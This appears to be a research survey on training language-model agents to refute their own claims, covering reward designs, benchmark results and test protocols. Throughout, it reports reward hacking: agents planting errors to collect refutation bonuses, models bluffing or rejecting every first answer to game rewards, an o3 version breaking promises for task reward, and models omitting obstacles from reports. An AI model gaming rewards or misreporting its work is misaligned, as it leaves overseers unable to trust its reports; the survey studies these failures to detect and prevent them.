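| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
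| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question correct? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

On the third task, the outside labels came from individual human annotators, which may be why ICM did better.

Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. Another Anthropic reward model assigned these scores, so they don't directly measure truthfulness.

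Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues re-examined these results in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. When they ran the published code on the third task, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. They also found that the TruthfulQA result may be inflated, because the consistency rules specified which answers to a question had to share a label, and those groupings came from the correct labels. If a model recognised one answer as false, the rules could force it to label others correctly too. The rules in BeliefBank also worked partly as an outside check.

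Much simpler methods did nearly as well. Shrivastava and colleagues found that showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100%. So the model mostly needed a demonstration of the task. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 improved accuracy by about ten points with correct labels, but usually not at all with labels from the simple methods.

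### Why the results differ

In majority-vote training, the model's latest answers set the standard for its reward, so it can earn more by changing the standard. In ICM, the pretrained model stays fixed while the program chooses labels. The simplified methods provide some evidence that this difference matters. On the larger training sets, some of them collapsed to 50–55% accuracy, close to chance, when the model produced new labels between updates. Shrivastava and colleagues could prevent the collapse by generating the labels once and keeping them fixed.

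ICM also uses a rule against contradictions to prevent its own version of the template answer, which is giving every claim the same label. Identical labels are easy to predict from one another. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule, the search almost always ended with identical labels on the task of choosing the more helpful response.

The fixed model also brings in information from outside the task, because it was trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it written by people who knew the right answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this argument formally. It treats coherence with a pretrained model as a preference for labels that can be described briefly using the model, and calls the process semi-supervised because pretraining supplies the supervision.

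This helps only if truth is the most salient pattern to the model. When Wen and colleagues created a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested simpler relatives of ICM on public statements that had both a political leaning and a fact-checker's verdict. They asked for factual correctness, but nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better. Most methods also lost more than ten points on mathematics problems when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions. Nobody would notice such failures without correct labels to compare against.

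Most claims in a good claim record are true, so there are few false examples to learn from. In their tests, when at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, every method that used no correct labels scored at most 0.75 at recognising malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance. Methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct label, as about mathematics.

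A method like ICM might help the agent recognise that a common belief about databases is a myth, but it can't replace logging in to server K.

### Training on consistency and training on accuracy

The Anthropic fellows who tried to measure vagueness also tested whether consistency training makes models better at seeking the truth, which they define as a model questioning its own beliefs through reasoning. They extended mutual predictability from true-or-false labels to written answers. Models with more predictable answers tended to rank higher in users' votes, even after accounting for the answers' length and style. Pretrained models were the best judges of predictability. Larger pretrained judges did better, but larger chat models did worse, perhaps because their training teaches them what people like. Users' votes also reflect what people like, so the correlation is only indirect evidence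 about truth.

To make a model's answers more consistent, the fellows had it answer a set of questions, then answer each again after reading its answers to the others. This made the model less likely to avoid true but unwelcome points. Training on consistency also improved its handling of confused concepts in philosophical and technical questions.

These gains rarely carried over to other measures. When the fellows trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, training had no effect or made the result worse about half the time. Training a model on forecast accuracy made its beliefs more consistent, but in these comparisons no kind of training made its forecasts more accurate. This would make sense if accurate beliefs tend to agree with one another but consistent beliefs can still be wrong.

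The Brier score was the reward that did improve forecasts. It penalizes an agent by the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent gives a claim 80% confidence, it loses 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. An agent with an 80% chance of being right loses 0.16 on average if it states 80% and 0.20 if it states 100%, so it does best by stating its real confidence.

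Scoring the confidence field of a claim record in this way would remove the agent's reason to plant errors, because it would lose points for a confident false claim and earn none back by refuting it. But someone still has to determine which claims are true. An agent can also lower its average penalty by recording only claims that are easy to get right.

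## Training on refutations that are checked from outside

An agent that grades itself can give itself any reward it likes. Rewarding only refutations that an outside check confirms prevents this, but the agent can still plant errors and refute them, because the errors are real and the check will confirm the refutations. Researchers have trained models on several rewards of this kind, mostly in mathematics and programming, where an answer key or a test run makes checking easy. Their methods work on answers the model has just written, not on a lasting record of claims.

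### A bonus for repairing the first answer

The first clear success was SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). A model solves a problem, is told that its solution might contain an error, and writes a second solution. During training, a program scores both answers against an answer key. The model has no key to correct itself with during testing, so the test measures intrinsic self-correction, although the model learned the skill from an outside check.

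Simpler methods had failed. When the researchers trained a model to imitate examples of successful corrections, it got better at correcting the mistakes it had made before training but worse at correcting its new ones. It also learned to leave its answers unchanged. One version, whose examples included right answers that stayed right, never turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result, because a model can score equally well on the training problems by fixing its errors or by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it.

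SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can then improve its score only by revising. In the second stage both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (second score − first score)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1. With α = 2, the four possible outcomes score as follows.

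| First answer | Second answer | Score for the two answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong answer followed by a right one receives more total reward than two right answers, so a model that could reliably fix a deliberate mistake might gain by making one. The strength of this incentive depends on whether the training credits the first answer with the bonus for correcting it. The reward for a right first answer weakens the incentive, and so does a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

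The results show no sign of planted errors. On MATH, a set of competition problems, first answers were 60.0% accurate with or without the bonus, while the bonus raised the accuracy of second answers from 62.6% to 64.4%. This is encouraging, but it comes from one 2024 model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and a stronger model trained for longer might learn to plant them.

The next table compares SCoRe with the untrained model and with two ways of imitating corrections. Kumar and colleagues report changed answers as shares of all problems. The last two columns convert these shares into recovery and harm rates.

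| Training | First answer | Second answer | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Imitating successful corrections and unchanged right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |

Training changed the effect of revision from an 11.2-point loss in accuracy to a 4.4-point gain. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones, so the model mainly learned when to leave an answer alone. Its break-even accuracy rose from about 24% to 86%.

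Part of the higher final score did not come from revision, since training on single answers alone raised first-answer accuracy to 61.8%. But for the same number of responses, revising solutions helped more than sampling additional ones. A majority vote among 32 solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote among 16 solutions, each revised once by the model, raised it by 10.5.

Revision helped more in programming. After training on one set of problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro raised its accuracy on a different test, HumanEval, from 52.4% to 64.6% by revising its answers. Before training, revision had raised it from 53.7% to 56.7%.

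### Paying a critic for the right verdict

A developer can also train a separate critic and leave the model that answers unchanged. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, did this with mathematics problems. An "actor" model answers, the critic judges the answer and comments on it, and the actor revises. They first tried three rewards for the critic, all based on what happened to the actor's answer:

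- 1 if the revised answer was right;
- the revised answer's score minus the original's;
- 1 for a repaired answer, 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right, and 0 otherwise.

With the first two rewards, the critic preserved right answers but did little to fix wrong ones. With the third, which is the closest to a refutation bonus, it fixed more wrong answers but turned no fewer right answers wrong. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

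To solve this, Xi and colleagues directly rewarded the critic's verdict on whether the original answer is right. In the first stage, the reward is 1 for a correct verdict. In the second, it is the revised answer's score plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic.

With this critic, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH rose from 45.7% to 58.4%. A critic trained only on examples raised it to 51.8%. The first critic's verdicts were right 85.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the second. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.7% to 87.7%, but on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, it rose only from 63.4% to 65.8%.

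The actor stayed fixed, so its first answers did not improve, and it needs the critic to keep these gains. For an agent with a claim record, the experiment suggests rewarding correct judgments that a claim is true as well as refutations. An agent that gets no reward for recognising true claims has little reason to learn to tell them from false ones.

### Misleading critics and deliberate errors

A model that learns only from helpful criticism could learn to give in to any criticism. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the Critic-Discernment Game. A prover solves a mathematics problem. If its answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without giving the solution. If the answer is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The prover doesn't know which critic it is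 facing and has to decide whether to change its answer.

The answer key determines the rewards. The helpful critic scores when the prover repairs a wrong answer, and the misleading critic scores when the prover abandons a right one. The prover's reward is:

| First answer | Final answer | Prover's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 + η |
| Right | Wrong | η |
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

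Because η is positive, being right throughout always scores more than making a mistake and fixing it. SCoRe's bonus doesn't guarantee this when α is above 1. The size of η may have had little effect, because the training selected successful games and used equal numbers of right first answers, resisted attacks and repaired mistakes.

After two rounds of the game, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.7% on 500 MATH problems and from 85.3% to 86.8% on GSM8K. Simply training the model on its own correct answers gave 50.8% and 87.2%, so the game contributed little to solving problems. It helped more with checking MATH solutions, where a combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms rose from 64.4 to 71.4.

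Wang and colleagues also gave each model the same extra practice in reviewing its work, then tested self-correction. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost by reviewing its answers.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No game | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Both critics | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| No helpful critic | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| No misleading critic | −1.2 | −0.5 |

The full game's advantage on MATH is about two problems in 500, which is weak evidence of an improvement there. The losses without one of the critics fit Wang and colleagues' explanation that a prover facing only one kind of critic learns to trust that critic too much or ignore it.

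Deliberate errors can also help train a critic. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' *SPC* (Self-Play Critic), a "sneaky generator" rewrites one correct step of a mathematical solution to make it wrong. To confirm the error, a third model finishes the solution several times from each version of the step. The new step counts as an error only if the model reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version. The generator gets a reward of 1 if it produces a confirmed error that the critic misses, and −1 otherwise. The critic judges both altered and unaltered steps, and gets 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

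After initial training on labelled examples, the critic judged 70.8% of steps correctly on ProcessBench, a test of mathematical reasoning. Two rounds of the game raised this to 77.7%, but the result depended on how strong a critic the generator played. In the second round, the generator at first beat the critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. Having the generator play an earlier, weaker critic instead raised accuracy to 77.7%.

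Making a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrite the steps that the critic rejected also raised its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems from 78.0% to 83.0%. A majority vote among five solutions scored 82.0%, and combining the two methods scored 85.2%.

The deliberate errors do no harm here because one model makes them, another earns a reward for finding them, and they never enter a record as claims. A developer could train an agent's critic in the same way on altered copies of the agent's entries, as long as an outside check established which copies were false.

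### Proofs without an answer key

A proof can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, so checking the conclusion isn't enough. *DeepSeekMath-V2* uses a trained language model, the verifier, to look for faults in each proof. A second check, called meta-verification, looks for faults that the verifier has invented. Without this second check, the verifier could appear thorough by criticising sound proofs.

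The prover is rewarded for the quality of its proof and for grading that proof accurately. This gives it an incentive to find and fix faults before submitting the proof, and to report those it can't fix. Planting a fault to report it would lower the reward for quality. As the prover improves, its proofs become harder to check, so the developers use more computation for verification and train the verifier on the resulting labels.

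A separate verifier judges the prover's work, but the verifier is also a language model. If the two share a misconception about what a theorem allows, the reward will reinforce it. The method is most useful when a careful reader can find the error from the text alone.

### Training critics on facts

The best evidence about factual truthfulness comes from *RLAC* (2025), whose name stands for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic. In its main experiment, a model writes short biographies, and training proceeds as follows:

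1. The generator writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each one and names a fact that is likely to be wrong.
3. FactScore, an automatic fact-checker, compares that fact with Wikipedia.
4. If the fact is false, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If it is true, the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. Training makes the winning biographies and the winning criticisms more likely.

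The critic names only one fact because a biography is entirely correct only if its most doubtful fact is correct. One side gains what the other loses, as in Schmidhuber's betting modules.

The next table gives the average number of facts in an eight-sentence biography by Qwen3-8B. The comparison method, FactTune-FS, checks every fact.

| Training | True facts | False facts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
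| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% |

The model made three quarters fewer false statements and a slightly larger number of true ones, so it didn't become more truthful by saying less. RLAC needed about 77,000 checks, compared with 439,000 for checking everything.

Two variations with the smaller Qwen3-4B show that both the outside check and the critic's training matter. Replacing the fact-checker's verdicts with random ones lowered the share of true facts from 61.9% to 60.7%. Using the real fact-checker but keeping the critic fixed raised the share to 82.5%, slightly higher than the 81.7% with a trained critic. But the generator had learned to satisfy the fixed critic partly by saying less, so the number of true facts fell from 19.6 to 17.8, while it rose to 21.6 with the trained critic.

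The main weakness of this evidence is that FactScore was used both to set the reward and to measure the result, so some of the gain may come from phrasing facts in ways that FactScore accepts. The test also covered only 50 people, all from a collection of Wikipedia biographies, so it doesn't show that the model became more truthful about databases or medicine.

The gains were much smaller in programming, where the critic proposes a test case that the program might fail. One Qwen model's average score on a group of programming tests rose from 50.8 to 53.2, and another's rose from 55.1 to 56.6. Training the critic mattered here too. Over three rounds, the share of test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with an untrained critic but stayed above 39% with a trained one.

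### Training an agent to use refutations

*FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied falsification to agents that search the web for many steps. In one example, the question gave several clues about a company, and the agent first proposed Alibaba. A second agent found that the year Alibaba went public, its finance chief's background and his appointment date didn't fit the clues. The first agent dropped Alibaba, searched again and found the right answer, VNET.

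The first agent, the Searcher, keeps notes on its evidence, its candidate answers and the conditions that each candidate must meet. At intervals, it sends the candidates to Falsifiers, which run on the same model but in separate conversations. Each Falsifier looks first for evidence against its candidate, then returns a verdict of "reject", "survive" or "uncertain". Even if it finds no contradictions, it may return "survive" only if it has found direct support for the main conditions. The Searcher removes rejected candidates and turns unresolved conditions into new searches.

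Dou and colleagues first trained the model on examples of successful searches, then used reinforcement learning with three rewards:

- one for a correct final answer;
- one for progress towards intermediate answers;
- one for each action, which another language model scores from −1 (harmful) to 2 (critical).

Useful actions include refuting an unsupported candidate, so the reward for refutation depends on a model's judgement, while the reward for the final answer depends on a reference answer. A Searcher could in principle raise its action scores by proposing weak candidates and rejecting them, but this would waste effort it needs to find the right answer.

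The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five search benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No Falsifier | Falsifier, no extra training | Falsifier and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 32.7 | 39.0 | 56.0 |
| GAIA | 65.0 | 62.1 | 72.8 |
| DeepSearchQA | 62.6 | 63.3 | 70.8 |
| xbench-2510 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 58.0 |
| WideSearch-en | 53.9 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| Average | 51.8 | 55.5 | 64.7 |

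Adding an untrained Falsifier raised the average by 3.7 points, but more than half of that gain came from WideSearch, and the score on GAIA fell. Training added another 9.2 points. Training on the examples alone brought the average to 60.5, and reinforcement learning with the finer rewards then brought it to 64.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer left the average at 60.1, no better than the examples alone.

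These are real gains in factual accuracy for an agent that can look things up. They show that training can teach an agent to act on refutations during a search, but not that the model makes fewer false claims when it answers from memory. They also don't show how many false claims remain in its notes.

### Rewarding admissions and persuasive arguments

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI tried rewarding a model for admitting what it did wrong. The model first answers, then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A judge scores this report only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Honest reports get the same reward whether the model behaved well or badly, so it can't gain by misbehaving in order to confess.

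GPT-5 Thinking often confessed when its main answer contained a lie or left out a failing, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. But the answer is rewarded separately from the confession, so the method is designed to expose falsehoods and doesn't directly train the model to avoid them. An agent could use these confessions to decide which entries to recheck.

Newer models don't necessarily report their failures more openly. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests, both models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The tests concerned ordinary reports, so they aren't evidence that confessions fail. Yet the same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which suggests that developers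 should measure openness about obstacles separately from overall good conduct.

Debate rewards a model for convincing a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive partly by best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several arguments and another model picks the most convincing. Debates raised accuracy from 48% without any help to 76% for model judges, and from 60% to 88% for human judges.

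These results concern the judges. They don't show that learning to win debates would make a model's own answers more accurate, because the experimenters assigned each debater its answer and used best-of-n selection, which doesn't retrain the model. A debater rewarded for persuading is also rewarded for defending a false answer well, unless the judge or the opponent can expose it.

### How a checked reward can teach bluffing

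An outside check can often confirm that a claim is wrong but not that it has no errors. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) show in *Honesty Is a Race* that this imbalance can teach a model to bluff. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker tests that input. If it answers "correct", it earns a smaller reward without any check. The researchers had tests that could have checked this answer but left them out to imitate bugs that tests miss.

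Let r be the reward for a confirmed counterexample, b the reward for answering "correct", and p the chance that the model's counterexample passes the check. On a buggy program, trying to find the bug earns p × r on average, while bluffing earns b for certain. Honesty pays only if

p × r ÷ b > 1

Suppose the payments agent reviews its entries and earns 1 for reporting "no error found", 1.3 for a confirmed refutation, and nothing for a refutation that fails the check. If 70% of its attempted refutations pass, an attempt earns 0.91 on average. The agent therefore earns more by reporting "no error found", even about a claim it knows to be false, so the reward for a refutation can be too small even when it is higher than the reward for reporting no error.

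Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on a logic task, two programming models and school mathematics problems, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". They measured honesty as how often the model gave the checkable answer when the case called for it. Every run with a ratio above 1 ended above 20% honesty. When the ratio was well below 1, honesty collapsed in most of the settings they tested.

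When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved at the task quickly enough. At a ratio of 0.95 on the logic task, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The checker rewarded only valid attempts, so the model got better at producing them until honesty earned the higher reward. In comparison runs, honest answers received a random reward with the same average as the checker's reward at the start. Honesty collapsed in all of these runs because getting better at the task didn't raise the reward. This is good evidence that a real check does more for honesty than a random reward of equal average size.

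Too large a bonus causes the opposite failure. The next table shows the share of correct programs that each programming model labeled as correct.

| Ratio p × r ÷ b | Qwen coder | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| 2 | 79% | 78% |
| 3 | 45% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models recognised 93% and 87% of buggy programs but also called about half of the correct ones buggy. These false refutations were never rewarded, since no counterexample to a correct program can be valid. Bottman and Oblomkov explain them as a side effect of learning to say "buggy" about programs that did have bugs. When they trained the coder only on buggy programs, it soon stopped calling any program correct. An agent can therefore make false refutations even when the check never confirms them.

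The bluffing models' internal activity still differed between the two kinds of case, but their answers no longer reflected the difference. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity on the logic task. In ten models that later collapsed, the same classifier still separated them with scores of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance.

One remedy is to start with a high reward and lower it after the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, honesty in three runs that began at a ratio of 0.92 fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. Three other runs used the same ratio but started from a model already trained with a reward for valid proofs alone. Their honesty never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%.

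Another remedy is to reward only checked verdicts, which works if both confirmations and refutations can be proved. On the logic task, models trained this way stayed 90% to 99.5% honest. The payments agent would have to log in to server K before it could earn a reward for confirming that the server runs version 4. But there may be no way to prove that a program has no bugs, and rewarding only refutations would push the agent towards rejecting every claim.

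The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results come from a single run, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to larger models. The comparison between an uncertain reward that is checked and a certain one that is not still applies to any agent that learns by raising its average score. Before choosing a refutation bonus, developers would need to measure how often the agent's attempted refutations pass the check, and measure again as training changes that rate.

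## How to test whether a self-refuting agent has become more truthful

A developer who can train a model could test the whole loop against controls. The simplest test uses questions with short, known answers, such as which database version a server runs, so that a program can mark the answers and count votes. The developer trains several versions of one agent, then asks them all the same hidden questions.

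### Five versions of one agent

1. Plain: the agent answers each question once, records the claim and never rereads it.
2. Vote: the plain agent answers each question several times and records the most common answer. It uses as much computation as the versions that criticise themselves.
3. Unrewarded self-critique: the agent searches its record and revises it, but refutations earn nothing.
4. Self-judged bonus: the agent earns a bonus whenever it declares one of its claims refuted.
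5. Outside-judged bonus: the agent earns the bonus only if an outside check confirms that the claim was false.

All the versions start from the same model and train on the same questions for the same number of steps, with the same basic reward for true claims and the same penalty for false ones. The outside-judged version gets extra information from the checks on its refutations, so the others should get the same number of extra checks on randomly chosen claims. Otherwise, any improvement might come from that information and not from the bonus.

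The hidden questions should include subjects that the training didn't cover, and a different program from the one that set the reward should mark the answers. The developer tests each version twice, with its search for errors on and off. The first test measures how well the loop removes errors from the agent's notes, and the second measures whether the model itself now makes fewer false claims.

### The vote that self-critique has to beat

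*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) provides a good method for running the vote. A model writes 16 independent answers to each question. By drawing smaller groups from these 16, the experimenter can calculate how accurate a vote among any number of them would be and how many tokens it would use. The experimenter then compares each self-critique method with a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

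Mirzaei made 36 such comparisons on mathematics problems, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. No method reliably beat the vote. In all 18 comparisons where the model inspected its own work, it scored below the vote, and ten of these differences were statistically reliable. On competition problems, the largest model scored 66.7% with Self-Refine and 73.0% with a vote using the same amount of compute. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) also found that the gains from self-refinement were small for the number of tokens it used.

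Self-critique can still be more accurate than voting. *CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to guide refinement. On one set of hard mathematics problems, this method scored 11.7 points higher than a vote among 20 answers, with nearly the same number of tokens. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve problems and check their own solutions. Using the trained checker to choose among several solutions was about 1 to 1.5 points more accurate than voting.

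An agent that rereads a long record also uses many input tokens, and counting them changes how many fresh answers a fair vote should include. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), checking one problem used as many output tokens as generating about eight fresh answers. When input tokens were also counted, checking was equivalent to generating 19. The developer should report both comparisons.

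A test should also record how often each version searches and revises. Mirzaei found that the smallest model, running Reflexion, judged all its answers correct and never tried again. Its scores did not show that it was doing no self-correction.

With 150 questions, the smallest difference Mirzaei could reliably detect was about five or six points. Reducing the typical margin of error to two points would take about 1,000 questions.

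### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | True claims as a share of all claims on the hidden questions | More false claims |
| Number and specificity of claims | Claims made, and separately checkable facts in each | Saying less, or saying it vaguely |
| Abstentions | Share of questions that the agent leaves unanswered | Avoiding hard questions |
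| Calibration | Share of claims that are true at each level of stated confidence | Confidence that doesn't match accuracy |
| Recovery and harm rates | Answers before revision compared with answers after it | Damage hidden by a net gain |
| Refutation precision | Share of refuted claims that were really false | False refutations |

Entries that a program can't read need a separate count, because repaired formatting can look like repaired reasoning.

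Abstentions are hard to combine with the other measures in a single score. *TruthRL* (2025) tried three training rewards for abstaining. A penalty of 0.5 made the model give more false answers, a reward of 0.5 made it abstain too often, and a reward of zero gave the best balance. A test report should therefore give the numbers of true answers, false answers and abstentions separately, so readers can decide how much each matters.

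The next table uses invented numbers to show why counting refutations isn't enough. Each version makes 900 claims, then removes the ones it refutes, without replacing them.

| Version | False at first | Refuted | Refuted and really false | True claims left | False claims left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90 | 0 | 0 | 810 | 90 | 90.0% |
| Vote | 72 | 0 | 0 | 828 | 72 | 92.0% |
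| Unrewarded self-critique | 90 | 40 | 30 | 800 | 60 | 93.0% |
| Self-judged bonus | 180 | 250 | 100 | 570 | 80 | 87.7% |
| Outside-judged bonus | 230 | 130 | 130 | 670 | 100 | 87.0% |

The outside-judged version refutes more than three times as many claims as the unrewarded one, and all its refutations are correct. Yet its final record is less truthful than the plain version's, which never checks anything, because only 74% of its first answers are true, compared with 90% for the plain version, and it doesn't find all the extra errors.

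### Detecting planted errors

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues came close to producing planted errors in a real training run. Their model normally earns separate rewards for a right first answer, a correct verdict on that answer and a right second answer. For this experiment, they removed the reward for the first answer and let the reward for the verdict influence how the model wrote that answer. The model began to call almost every first answer wrong. Jiang and colleagues explain that it could now earn a reward by giving an arbitrary first answer and correctly rejecting it. Final accuracy still rose normally, so an experimenter who looked only at final answers would have missed the problem.

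The most direct test is to compare first answers from versions of the agent trained with and without the bonus for self-refutation. If the bonus makes first answers less accurate, the agent may be planting errors to refute later, or it may just have become careless. To tell these apart, the developer can ask the same questions in new conversations where there is no record and nothing to refute. If the agent usually answers correctly there, it probably knew the truth when it recorded the false claim.

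An agent might behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a method that makes this recognition less likely. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the program grading it rewarded finishing a task, and another copy on invented documents saying that the program rewarded honesty. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise.

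The model was a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training, without safety training. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that finishing the task earned the reward, and 9% when they said that honesty did. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. To look for planted errors, a developer could train one copy of the agent on documents saying that refutations earn a bonus and another on documents saying that they don't. If the copy that expects a bonus gives more wrong first answers, that is strong evidence of planting. The two copies should be compared with each other, not with the original agent, because both sets of documents made the earlier o3 version break fewer promises.

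The test data can also contain other signs of gaming:

- The reward rises while accuracy on hidden questions falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward kept rising as its accuracy fell, and recommends rewarding good behaviour only when the answer is correct. That wouldn't stop planting, because an agent can replace a planted error with the right answer.
- The agent finds its own errors much more easily than equally difficult errors that the developer has inserted.
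- Refutations are concentrated among claims that are cheap to check, or come soon after the agent makes the claim.

None of these signs proves that the agent planted errors. For example, an honest agent with little time might also start with the claims that are easiest to check.

### Seeding the record with consistent falsehoods

The developer also needs to know whether the agent can find false claims that don't contradict anything. One way is to put three groups of claims in its record, all equally easy to check from outside:

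- false claims that agree with one another;
- false claims that contradict other entries;
- true claims.

The share of each group that the agent withdraws shows how its search works. An agent that only looks for contradictions will find many of the errors in the second group and almost none in the first. Withdrawals from the third group are false alarms.

Pasting false claims into the record could make the test too easy. When Tsui allowed up to 4,096 tokens for each response, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 94% of errors in the user's message but only 51% of the same errors in its own reply. It is better to have the agent write the false claims itself. For example, the developer could give it last year's inventory, which lists every server in the payments cluster as running version 3, and let it record twenty claims from it. Every server now runs version 4, so the claims are consistent but false, and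 the agent could refute any of them by logging in.

A developer can also train the false belief into the model with invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did. This tests the harder case, in which the model's memory supports the error. With either method, the seeded claims should earn no bonus and shouldn't count towards the main truthfulness score, because the developer caused those errors.

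### More experiments, but few more discoveries

*ULTRADISCOVERY*, from October 2026, is the closest comparison of self-critique with falsification. Its agents explore a simulated world and can take 200 actions, such as reading an instrument or changing an object. They start with a theory that treats every object as a separate individual. But several objects can share one hidden identity, and the agents have to work this out from evidence scattered across the world.

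An agent can make 18 findings, each of which counts only if the agent has produced the evidence and stated the conclusion in its notes. The researchers tested five models with a basic setup and with three additions. Under self-critique, the model reviewed its notes every ten actions and listed beliefs that later evidence had contradicted. Under falsification, it kept up to five rival explanations, each with a test and a predicted result, and dropped an explanation after two failed predictions. Under evolution, it repeatedly altered four candidate explanations and kept those that best fitted past observations.

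| Addition | Extra model calls per run | Change in findings, out of 18 | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | 9–12 | +0.23 | −0.08 to +0.55 |
| Falsification | 163–210 | +0.26 | −0.03 to +0.56 |
| Evolution | about 214 | +0.18 | −0.10 to +0.50 |

All three intervals include zero, so the additions may have had no effect. Falsification did make the agents experiment more. Runs in which an agent never intervened in the world fell from 18 of 39 to 5. Counting an agent's tests is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what it gets right.

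An agent can correctly refute one of its own claims and still end up with a wrong theory, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in one run of the basic setup. After Sol fed one of the world's creatures, a counter read 17 instead of 16, and Sol attributed the rise to the feeding. It then found the same rise in a period when it had done nothing, and withdrew the claim. But its later conclusions went beyond its evidence, and it finally predicted readings of 0, 8 and 16 when the correct ones were 35, 3 and 18. When the eleven models in the main study had to find the new theory themselves, they rejected the old one in an average of 46% of runs, but none found the hidden identities.

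The comparison is well controlled in some respects. Every version had the same number of actions, and the model that judged the notes wasn't told which version had written them. But the additions used extra computation, and the study didn't compare them with a vote that used the same amount. It also counted discoveries but not false claims. Because the agents were prompted to falsify their ideas and earned no reward for refuting themselves, the study is evidence about prompting rather than about training with a bonus.

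### When a model repeats its mistakes

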